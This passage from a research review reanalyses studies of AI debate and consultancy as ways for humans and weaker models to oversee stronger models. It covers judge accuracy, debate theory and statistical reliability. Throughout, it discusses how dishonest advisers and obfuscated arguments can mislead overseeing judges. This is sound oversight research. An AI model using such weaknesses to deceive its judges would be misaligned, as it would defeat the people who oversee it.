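| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 62.5% (10 of 16) | 6.1% (11 of 180) | 10.2 | 11.3 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 29.6% (8 of 27) | 6.4% (11 of 171) | 4.6 | 6.3 | 84.8% |
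| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 17.9% (5 of 28) | 10.5% (17 of 162) | 1.7 | 5.8 | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 23.3% (7 of 30) | 13.6% (22 of 162) | 1.7 | 5.4 | 76.6% |

Three changes were significant after correction for multiple comparisons: the gains from debate for people (p = 0.028) and GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044), and Claude Sonnet 4's loss under consultancy (p = 0.041). The other changes were not significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's loss under debate came close.

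People under consultancy lost 44% of their right answers and corrected 41% of their wrong ones. As a group, they ended up close to a judge who always adopted the answer of a randomly assigned consultant, for whom both figures would be 50%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate did better than consultancy because it turned fewer right answers into wrong ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (4 of 38 with debate, 18 of 41 with consultancy). It did not correct more errors. However, the two groups' accuracy differed by ten points at the start, and the gap in their final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points.

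### How much the starting point explains

Debate raised people's accuracy by 16.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 6.3. The title of the paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, puts this down to a difference between people and models. But the people started at 41% and Claude at 85%, and both gave up right answers at the same rate, 10.5%. The formula shows what would happen if each judge kept its own rates but began where the other did:

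| | Starting at 41.3% | Starting at 85.3% |
|---|---|---|
| People's correction and loss rates | +16.3 points | −3.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4's correction and loss rates | +6.1 points | −6.3 points |

A judge that started at Claude's accuracy would also have become less accurate with people's rates, but Claude's rates would have improved a judge that started at people's accuracy. The difference in starting accuracy accounts for between 12 and 20 of the 22.6 points separating the two results, depending on whether one changes the starting accuracy or the rates first.

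This calculation assumes that the rates don't depend on the starting point, but they may. Claude was wrong about only 28 of the 190 debates it judged, and those were presumably the hard ones. Results from the human judges give the assumption some support. Debate corrected 6 of the 18 errors made by people with a true general view and 13 of the 36 made by people with a false one, about a third in both cases. People with false views gained far more accuracy (from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below 50%) than people with true ones (from 61.7% to 70.2%), mostly because they had more errors to correct.

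The debates probably moved people towards the truth, because people corrected wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they spoiled right ones. If they had just guessed again, the two rates would have been the same. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. People began below the 50% that guessing would give, so guessing again would have tended to improve their accuracy, and their final accuracy of 57.6% (95% interval 47% to 67%) isn't clearly better than guessing.

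GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy, so their starting accuracy cannot explain why GPT-5.2 improved after reading the debates and Claude got worse. Roughly two-thirds of the difference between them comes from how often they abandoned right answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 2 of its 168 right answers, and Claude abandoned 17 of its 162. Carro and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, but GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as Claude on these claims before the debates and still improved.

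Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models a starting point like their human sample's. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, to assign each judge a true or false general belief about the topic. The five commercial models then started between 50% and 54%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 9.9 points and GPT-4o's by 7.1. The other three models' scores changed by less than two points in either direction, and none matched the human gain.

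This is weak evidence that people are better than models at learning from debates, because the prompt told the models both to respond from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that kept its false answer may just have been following the first one, so this is a poor test of how a model would treat a mistake of its own.

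### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposed beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They took 121 true-or-false claims from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics.

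The judges assessed each claim before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o. They could question these advisers under both protocols. The consultant defended a randomly assigned side. The researchers gave the advisers reference sources to cite, so the judges lacked some of the advisers' source material as well as expertise.

The published percentages imply these rates:

| Judges and protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Loss rate |
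|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 56.0% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

As in the study by Carro and colleagues, debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of errors, and debate did better because it turned fewer right answers into wrong ones. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison because it includes many more sessions and the groups started at similar accuracy. But the sessions come from only 68 people, who each judged several claims, so tests that treat the sessions as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

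The abstract gives debate's benefit as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Measured against their own first answers, both groups gained about seven points from debate. The mainstream figure is much larger because those judges lost more than seven points under consultancy, while sceptics gained five. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

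Mainstream judges who had the right answer were therefore most at risk when a consultant argued for the wrong one. They switched to the wrong answer in about 60% of such sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with a consultant often triggered resistance, but by their counts judges switched sides in about 60% of sessions where the consultant opposed them.

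Consultancy misled judges more often when they were unsure at first. Among judges whose initial confidence was below 40 out of 100, consultancy turned 41% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 12% for debate. Above 70, the figures were 27% and 13%. The consultancy judges were also badly calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, was 0.335, where lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and debate judges did only slightly better than that, at 0.231.

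A later version of the study adds human judgments of climate claims. In it, Rahman and colleagues report that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate. The lead on COVID-19 was about 10 points, so the 4-point lead was presumably on climate.

### When checking makes a wrong answer more convincing

Recchia and colleagues tested a more ordinary adviser than a consultant that is wrong half the time. In their earlier experiment, people who talked to a model that was right three-quarters of the time did worse than the model alone. For the main study, they recruited 106 freelancers and gave them much more time.

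Each participant answered 48 questions on law, medicine and Lojban, as in the earlier experiment. For each question, they gave a probability for each of two options, then gave new probabilities after reading GPT-4's answer and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

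Participants who received the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). After about 16 hours of research per person, neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4. In the first of two waves of recruits, those with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), but the second wave showed no such difference.

The advice helped on average. Participants started near even odds on the right answer, and those odds roughly tripled by the end. The advice did harm only on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. On these, participants moved towards the wrong answer when they read it, and became more confident in it after doing their own research. They moved less towards GPT-4's answer than they did when it was right, so the research helped somewhat.

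Their written explanations suggest how this happened. Many searched for something that contradicted GPT-4, failed to find it, and took that as confirmation. One participant, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The lists of research questions seem to have been too weak to prevent this. Experts thought that at least one question on each list would help a layperson find the error, but that only 39% of all the questions would.

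Recchia and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They limit their conclusion to the two simple protocols they tried, neither of which was a debate with rebuttals.

### Deference to the adviser

The simplest reason a judge gets worse is that it adopts the adviser's answer when it should have kept its own. There is good evidence of this in consultancy. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people corrected wrong answers at almost the same rate as they lost right ones, as they would if it made no difference whether the consultant was right. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved similarly when it was assigned a belief. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false, moving closer to 50% in both cases.

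The judges of COVID-19 claims were better at telling good advice from bad. When a consultant opposed their first answer, they switched in 75% of the sessions in which the consultant was right, but also in 51% of those in which it was wrong.

Deference lowers accuracy only when the adviser is wrong more often than the judge would have been. With a better adviser, it can look like successful oversight, as in open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others in which people chatting with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

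Recchia and colleagues infer that many participants answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model. In a hypothetical case, someone who knows 40% of the answers and defers on the others to a model that gets 75% of those right will score 85% without catching any of the model's errors. As the questions get harder, the person knows fewer answers and the score falls towards the model's own. The message counts have another possible explanation, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

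### Persuasive falsehoods

Advice might also do harm because the false side has better arguments, although the 2018 proposal assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The figures for debate mostly count against this explanation. For people and for all five commercial models without an assigned belief, the correction rate was higher than the loss rate. Even Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. It lost accuracy because it started with almost six times as many right answers as wrong ones.

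The best evidence that falsehoods can be persuasive comes from an experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which panels of model judges read a debate and then discussed it. Some members of each panel were given a true general belief and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with a true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with a false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

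This evidence is weak because the difference between lone judges in these panels is not statistically significant, and panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Part of the fall under unanimity also comes from counting panels that failed to agree as wrong. The discussions give clearer evidence of conformity, because judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than judges in the majority.

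### Distraction from a sound first answer

A judge that knows the answer may do worse simply because it ignores what it knows and decides from the transcript. Carro and colleagues found strong signs of this in three small open models. Without an assigned belief, the models scored between 68% and 74% before debate and 10 to 25 points lower afterward. Only Gemma 3 4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

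Each debate appeared in two orders, and the order had no bearing on which side was right. Yet Llama 3.1 8B was 83.3% accurate when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma scored 67.7% and 27.3%. For each model, the verdict must have depended on the order in at least 40% of debates. Both models could answer many of the questions correctly, but after reading a debate they often favoured the argument they had read first. Gemma's stated confidence stayed above 93 throughout, so it was no use for detecting the problem.

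Order does not explain Claude Sonnet 4's losses as easily, because Carro and colleagues found no significant order effect in its verdicts. However, they tested this only when the model had an assigned belief.

Debate can also strengthen a judge's mistake by supplying arguments for it. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it had been assigned a false belief and rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when it had been assigned a true one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy changed in the same directions, but by less. Debate doesn't always have this effect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and people became more accurate whether they started with a true or false belief. The conflicting instructions in the prompt could also have caused the pattern in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.

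None of the three studies included judges who answered twice with no advice in between, so some of the apparent harm may come just from being asked again. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, got worse at school mathematics problems when it reconsidered its own answers. A control without advice would show how many of Claude Sonnet 4's 17 lost answers were due to the debate.

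## Later debate theory against the experiments (2023–2026)

The 2018 theorem showed that debate could let a weak judge decide questions far harder than it could answer alone, provided the debaters had unlimited computing power. By 2020, the problem of obfuscated arguments had removed most of that advantage for debaters with realistic limits. Four later papers work out how much of it can be recovered. They report no experiments, but they change what the theory predicts.

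Three of the four papers use a review of published studies as an example, and one version of it can illustrate all four. Alice claims that most of 99 trials on caffeine and student learning are sound and show a benefit. Bob disputes this. The human judge can assess one trial but doesn't have time to read all 99.

### Writing everything out and checking one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole review, with a verdict on every trial and her reasons. Bob reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Whoever is honest needs little more computation than the review itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays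 the same however long the review is.

Human raters disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice excludes a trial and puts the chance that a rater would call its methods clearly flawed at 3/4. If Bob objects, raters vote on that trial, and Alice loses if the share who call its methods clearly flawed is too far from 3/4. The number of ratings needed depends on how much small errors in such probabilities could change the review's conclusion, but not on the length of the review. With the constants in the published protocol, even a conclusion that is fairly insensitive to these errors requires millions of ratings of the one disputed step. The theorem shows how the number of ratings grows, but nobody could use the protocol as it stands.

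This approach deals with obfuscated arguments by stating every step. Bob can find the flaw because he can go through all the steps and predict what a person would say about each one. But Alice must write the whole argument down, and it must be one that people could check in full if they had the time.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice's review comes down to a million elementary steps, each combining two earlier one-bit values into a new one. Bob needs 20 bits to name one step. The judge reads those 20 bits, Alice's value for that step and the two values it depends on, 23 bits in all. Doubling the length of the review adds one bit. More generally, a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class that the 2018 theorem covers, by reading a number of bits that grows only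 logarithmically with the question's length.

The result requires all-powerful debaters and a judge who never errs, and it sets no limit on how much the debaters write. It measures how much the judge reads, not how hard the judging is.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Prover–estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, addresses obfuscated arguments without making Alice write everything out. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice split her claim into subclaims and change Bob's role to estimating how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a subclaim that a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she got the direction right.

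Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine true and one false, and neither side can tell which is false. In the older protocol, Bob had to guess. Now he can say that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Because she can't tell which subclaim is false, she gains nothing on average.

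The same move can defeat an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can insist that one is false without saying which. His probability for each subclaim is then only 10 points off, but his view of the conclusion is completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. ρ is 10 for a conclusion that needs all of ten subclaims, and about 4 for a majority vote in which two-thirds of the trials support Alice.

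Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim. If both conditions hold for nearly all questions, debaters trained until neither can do better will give the right answer on nearly all of them. If Alice has no stable way to split her claim, she loses even when she is right.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a split. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten, so Alice couldn't present 99 trials at once. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors.

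### Checking at random

The same three researchers and one of the original authors later designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states which of the 99 trials support her. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick at random one of the trials she named, and the debate moves to that trial.

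If Alice is lying about the majority, no more than 49 trials really support her, and the rest of her count must be false:

| Trials Alice counts as supporting her | False entries if there is no majority | Chance that one random check hits a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | At least 50 | 51% |
| 66 | At least 17 | 26% |
| 55 | At least 6 | 11% |
| 50 | At least 1 | 2% |

At 66 trials, ten random checks would expose the lie about 95% of the time. At 50, Bob would have to check all of them to be sure.

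Claims about single trials may need splitting too. With *d* levels of splitting, one run of the protocol catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 runs would catch the lie at least 99% of the time. By comparison, exploring every branch of a three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each split would take almost a million checks.

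Prover–estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the opponent does. Bob only needs to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her entries, and doesn't have to know whether any of them are false.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. This is a problem for long chains of reasoning. The obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano constructed splits in two ten times, and both halves are needed at each split. So ρ is 2, and the protocol takes about 2^10, or 1,024, checks, which is as many as the argument has steps.

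In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that debate would suit chains of reasoning better than judgments that weigh many weak pieces of evidence. The later theory suggests the opposite if the debaters cannot find the flaws themselves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using proofs that a computer can check for mathematical subclaims and debate for the fuzzier ones.

### What each result assumes

| Result | Debaters | Task | Judge |
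|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Can predict human judgments and check every step | People could check the full argument, given enough time | Right about the disputed step, or right on average over many raters |
| Prover–estimator debate | Alice can answer every subclaim, and Bob has somewhat more computing power | A stable way to split the claim exists | Right about the last subclaim |
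| Debate query complexity | Unlimited | Any question in PSPACE | Never errs |
| Random checking | Alice can answer every subclaim, and Bob understands the structure of her argument | A stable way to split the claim exists | Right about the last subclaim |

All four rely on a final judge who is right, at least on average. Random errors by the judge could make the verdict much less reliable. Suppose the judge in the caffeine example assesses each trial correctly 95% of the time, and Alice loses if any of ten checks goes against her. With 66 trials counted, she loses 96% of the time if she is lying, but she also loses 40% of the time if she is honest. Adding checks makes the judge more likely to reject a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses this trade-off for a single adviser.

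*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects to a different assumption, that developers will have two equally able models, one of them truthful. It develops proofs that need only one adviser. According to Li and colleagues, such proofs exist for conclusions that would still hold if a small share of the human judgments were wrong. If so, arguments stable enough for random checking may often not need an opponent.

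### An attempt to train prover–estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first attempt to train language models under the prover–estimator rules. They used stories and questions from QuALITY. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and the prover split that claim into subclaims. The prover and estimator both started from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and the estimator could read the story. A stronger commercial model stood in for the human judge and voted several times on each final subclaim.

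Training ran for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round to make its probabilities more accurate and the prover every fifth round by reinforcement learning. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities were often close to 50% even though it had the story. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and it behaved much like the original model. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

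According to Guan and Hou, incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisy, the noisy verdicts gave the estimator little to learn from, and the poor estimator gave the prover no useful signal. They conclude that the problem is structural, meaning that a good equilibrium can exist even if ordinary training can't reach it. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes, and these would produce the same flat curves. They planned comparisons with a single model and with conventional debate but report results for neither.

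The prover barely changed, so the experiment also cannot show whether training would have made it honest. The abstract describes agents settling into degenerate strategies, but the training curves look more like those of agents that never learned a strategy. The experiment did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

### Scoring the predictions

The theory and trials up to 2020 implied four predictions. The table splits the second into two and adds the original proposal's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

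| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Debate will not help a judge who can already solve the task | Khan and colleagues: debate did worse than a single model on nine of ten benchmarks. Kenton and colleagues: a judge lost accuracy on closed questions when copies of itself debated | Right, but the theory did not anticipate harm |
| Debate will beat direct answering on visible tasks if the judge can check the disputed steps | Elasky and colleagues: clear gains in three of five pairings on code and puzzles, mixed results in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues: little or no gain for the weaker judges | Partly supported |
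| Debate will beat consultancy where the right answer has no short proof | Debate usually beat consultancy, but no study compared tasks with and without short proofs | Lead supported, reason untested |
| The gain will grow with rounds until the dispute reaches a checkable step | Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues: later rounds added little or nothing | Not fairly tested |
| If neither debater can find the flaw, the gain will vanish | Barnes and Christiano: constructed examples, no win rates. Li and colleagues: random checks can still work if the argument is stable | Too broad in theory, unmeasured in practice |
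| It is harder to lie than to refute a lie | Khan, Kenton and their colleagues: debaters won more often with the right answer. Barnes and colleagues: dishonest debaters often escaped in physics | Often true, not reliably |

The first prediction is about single questions, so it is consistent with the gain that Carro and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. That judge was right 85% of the time before the debates, which left some errors to correct. The harm to other judges is a more serious problem for the theory, which assumes that a judge can ignore advice it doesn't need.

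The theory may imply that extra rounds don't help on programming problems, even though the missing benefit looks like the clearest failure. A correct program must work for every input, so a single failing input refutes the claim that it is right. This has the same form as the holiday example from 2018, where one claim and one rebuttal are enough. If a critic names a failing input in its opening statement, a judge who can trace the program can check it without further rounds. Longer debates should matter only if the first objection is hard to check.

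### Theory refuted, or theory not tried

Most of the remaining disappointing results come from experiments that did not meet the theory's conditions. The theorems describe debaters who play optimally, but almost all the experiments prompted models that had no training in debate. The self-play study trained its debaters, but on hidden passages and with at most two turns. The image experiments came closest to optimal play because a search program chose the moves. Accuracy in those experiments fell when the sides alternated over more turns, which is the best evidence against the prediction about rounds. However, the theorem does not cover this case, because the judge lacked evidence rather than ability.

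Experiments have barely tested the condition on rounds. Most had no rule that narrowed the dispute, so six rounds brought the judge no closer to a single disputed step than one round did.

In some experiments, judges failed to meet the requirement that they be right about single steps. They misread simple logic in the study by Kenton and colleagues and made elementary arithmetic mistakes in the one by Elasky and colleagues. These errors count against relying on a theorem that assumes a reliable judge when the judges are like these, though they don't refute the theorem itself. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes. None of the debate studies reports how often its judge was right about an isolated step, so it is hard to say how far each was from meeting the requirement.

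### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, the experimenters would first show the judge single steps, without any debate, and keep only tasks on which it is nearly always right about a step but often wrong about the whole. They would also need to check that the debaters can solve the subclaims. Guan and Hou recommend a similar order for their own protocol. They would first make the final verdicts reliable, then get coherent subclaims through prompting alone, then train the estimator by itself, and only then train both sides together.

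The rules would have to make the debaters split the disputed claim in each round and end at a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also advise giving the debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always trains against a strong opponent. Without a test of whether training has worked, a failure could always be blamed on too little training. Their theory provides such a test, because an honest prover with a stable argument can secure a known minimum payoff.

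Comparing debate with direct answering and open consultancy would show whether debate helps. Stopping debates after one, two or more splits would show whether any benefit comes from narrowing the dispute. Having the judge check a randomly chosen step would show how much of the benefit depends on the critic's ability to pick the right step.

Finally, the experimenters would take both fragile and stable arguments and plant flaws that neither debater can find. The two kinds of argument could be nearly identical. For example, one review could count 50 supporting trials out of 99, and another could count 66. If the later theory is right, a few random checks should usually expose a false majority in the review that counts 66, but almost never in the one that counts 50.

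## How firm the reported reversals are

Many of the reported changes in debate's performance rest on a comparison that was statistically significant in one setting and not in another. That pattern alone doesn't show that the settings differ. Suppose debate raises accuracy by 10 points on one task and 6 points on another, and each gain has a margin of error of just under 9 points. Only the 10-point gain is significant, but the gains differ by 4 points with a margin of error of about 12 points, so debate may well help equally on both tasks.

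### Testing the difference between two differences

To show that debate's effect changed, researchers have to test the change itself, using an interaction test. If D₁ and D₂ are debate's gains over another protocol in two conditions, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors, then

z = (D₁ − D₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A value of z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The standard errors depend mainly on the number of questions. Kenton and colleagues used 128 for each task. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the 95% margin on its accuracy is

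1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 128) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points

If the samples are independent, comparing two protocols multiplies this margin by √2, to 11 points. Comparing the result with the same difference on another task multiplies it by √2 again, to 16 points. Pooling five tasks reduces the margin on a difference between protocols to 5 points, which is still too wide for small gains. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain, an experiment needs

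(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 3,700 questions per protocol

Researchers can narrow these figures by giving both protocols the same questions. Questions that the judge gets right under both protocols, or wrong under both, then add nothing to the difference between them, so the standard error depends mainly on *d*, the share of questions on which the verdicts differ. For *n* questions, it is roughly √(d/n). If the two sets of verdicts were independent and each 70% accurate, they would differ on 42% of questions. The real share is probably lower, because hard questions tend to be hard under both protocols.

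| 95% margin, in points | Independent samples | Paired, verdicts differ on 25% | Paired, verdicts differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between protocols, 128 questions | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Difference between two tasks' differences | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Difference between protocols, five tasks pooled | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Questions needed to detect a 3-point gain | 3,700 per protocol | 2,200, each judged twice | 900, each judged twice |

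Pairing helps less with comparisons between tasks, because a story question has no counterpart among the mathematics problems. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the difference between debate's gain on the 384 hidden-passage questions and its gain on the 640 closed questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, if verdicts differ on a quarter of the questions.

If debate significantly helps in one condition and significantly hurts in another, the difference between the two effects must also be significant, so a true reversal needs no separate interaction test. When debate's advantage merely disappears in the second condition, the difference may not be significant, and most of the reported changes are of this kind.

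### One p-value among many

On closed questions, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that did significantly better with debate than without it (p = 0.037). With four judges, there were four chances to find such a result. Holm's method, a standard correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and no corrected value may be lower than the one before it.

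Gemini Pro 1.0 had a p-value of 0.1, so GPT-3.5's p-value ranked no higher than third of the four, counting from the smallest. If it was third, Holm's method doubles it to 0.074, and if it was the smallest, the corrected value is 0.148. Either way, the result misses the 5% threshold. A more lenient correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results, would give 0.049 at best. These corrections cover only the four tests of debate against direct answering on closed questions. The design allows 39 comparisons across all judges, task types and pairs of protocols.

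The size of GPT-3.5's gain is also uncertain. If verdicts differed on a quarter of the questions, a p-value of 0.037 corresponds to a gain of about 4 points, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 8. A gain smaller than about 4 points would not have been significant, so if the true gain is 2 points, any significant gain found in an experiment of this size will be at least roughly double the true one.

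The image task shows why comparing p-values is misleading. Under the same assumption, the p-value of 0.11 for debate against direct answering corresponds to a gap of about 7 points in one direction or the other. That gap is larger than GPT-3.5's significant gain, but it comes from 128 questions instead of 640.

The conflicting statements about consultancy on images in Kenton and colleagues' preprint also appear in the published NeurIPS version. Both could be true only if consultancy was significantly worse than direct answering but not significantly worse than debate, which isn't what the main text says.

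Gemini Pro 1.5 is the exception among the four judges. Its gain and its loss both met the 5% significance threshold that Kenton and colleagues used, so its reversal needs no separate interaction test.

### Corrected p-values and direct comparisons

Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. For people who judged debates, an exact test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.003 before correction, and the corrected value is 0.028. Correction raises the p-value from 0.007 to 0.044 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.017 to 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 4's loss. Claude's loss would therefore have been significant if it had been the only test in the study, and its uncorrected interval runs from about 2 to 11 points. The corrected p-value is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that debate left Claude's accuracy unchanged.

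Carro and colleagues say that debate improved people's accuracy and that consultancy did not, with corrected p-values of 0.028 and 1.0. Those two p-values make the protocols look further apart than they are. The published counts imply these direct comparisons:

| Comparison | Changes in accuracy | Difference between the changes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate and consultancy | +16.3 and −2.5 points | 18.8 points (2 to 36) |
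| Debate, people and Claude Sonnet 4 | +16.3 and −6.3 points | 22.6 points (12 to 33) |
| Debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.6 and −6.3 points | 11.9 points (6 to 18) |

The difference between debate and consultancy has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03, so it would not be significant after even a modest correction for multiple comparisons. The contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude is firmer than Claude's loss alone, because the two models moved in opposite directions. However, these two judges had the most extreme results of the five, and choosing them after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast.

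The model judges' results also rest on fewer questions than they appear to. Carro and colleagues showed each of 100 debates in two orders, and their p-values match a test that treats the roughly 200 verdicts as independent. If the order never affected a verdict, GPT-5.2's 13 corrections and 2 losses would amount to only about 7 and 1 independent verdicts, and the uncorrected p-value would be 0.07. The true p-value is probably between 0.007 and 0.07. Under the same assumption, the interval for the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude widens to 3–21 points, which still excludes zero.

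Each person judged only one debate, which avoids that problem, but the debates covered just ten topics. If answers within a topic had a correlation of just 0.05, the corrected p-value for the human gain would rise from 0.028 to above 0.1. Carro and colleagues chose the study's size to detect a different interaction, between protocol and prior belief. Even for that, their minimum of 200 participants would reliably detect only a large interaction, in which effects typically differ by about 12 points when accuracy is near 50%.

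### A prompt outside the interval

Elasky and colleagues corrected for their five main comparisons, and all three gains remained significant. They made about 30 comparisons in total and left any wider correction to readers. The strictest correction, multiplying every p-value by 30, would raise the Opus pairing's p-value from 0.003 to 0.09, so that gain would no longer be significant, but the other two would.

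In the other two pairings, gains of about 3 and 5 points would have been reliably detectable. Each is about 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detection.

The difference between pairings passes an interaction test. On code, debate's lead over consultancy was 12.6 points larger with the stronger Qwen pairing than with gpt-oss, with a margin of error of about 4 points. After Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt, debate led by 7.3 points with the Qwen pairing and trailed by 1.6 points with gpt-oss. The gap was still 8.9 points, with a margin of error of at most about 5.

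But the size of the gain is much less certain than its 95% interval suggests. With the original prompt, the interval for the stronger Qwen pairing ran from 10.5 to 17.8 points. With the simpler prompt, the gain was only 7.3 points. The interval accounts for variation between samples of problems but not between prompts, which few debate studies have measured.

### Five tasks are a small sample of tasks

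The choice of datasets is a similar limitation. Kenton and colleagues calculated their intervals as if the questions within each type of task were independent draws from one source. That is reasonable for a claim about those particular datasets, but for a claim about closed questions in general, the sample is only five datasets.

Suppose debate's measured gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points, some of which is sampling noise. The margin on the average gain is then much wider than it is when researchers pool the questions:

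| Type of task | Tasks | Margin from pooled questions | Margin from treating tasks as the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 5 | ±4 | ±7 |
| Hidden passage | 3 | ±5 | ±15 |
| Image | 1 | ±9 | Impossible to calculate |

Adding questions to the same datasets would narrow the pooled margins but do little to narrow the others. Extra MMMU questions, however many, can't show how debate works on images in general. The best support for the hidden-passage result comes from another study, in which Khan and colleagues found a gain of 28 points with different models. That study also used QuALITY, so it is another test on the same dataset.

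### Saturated and mislabelled questions

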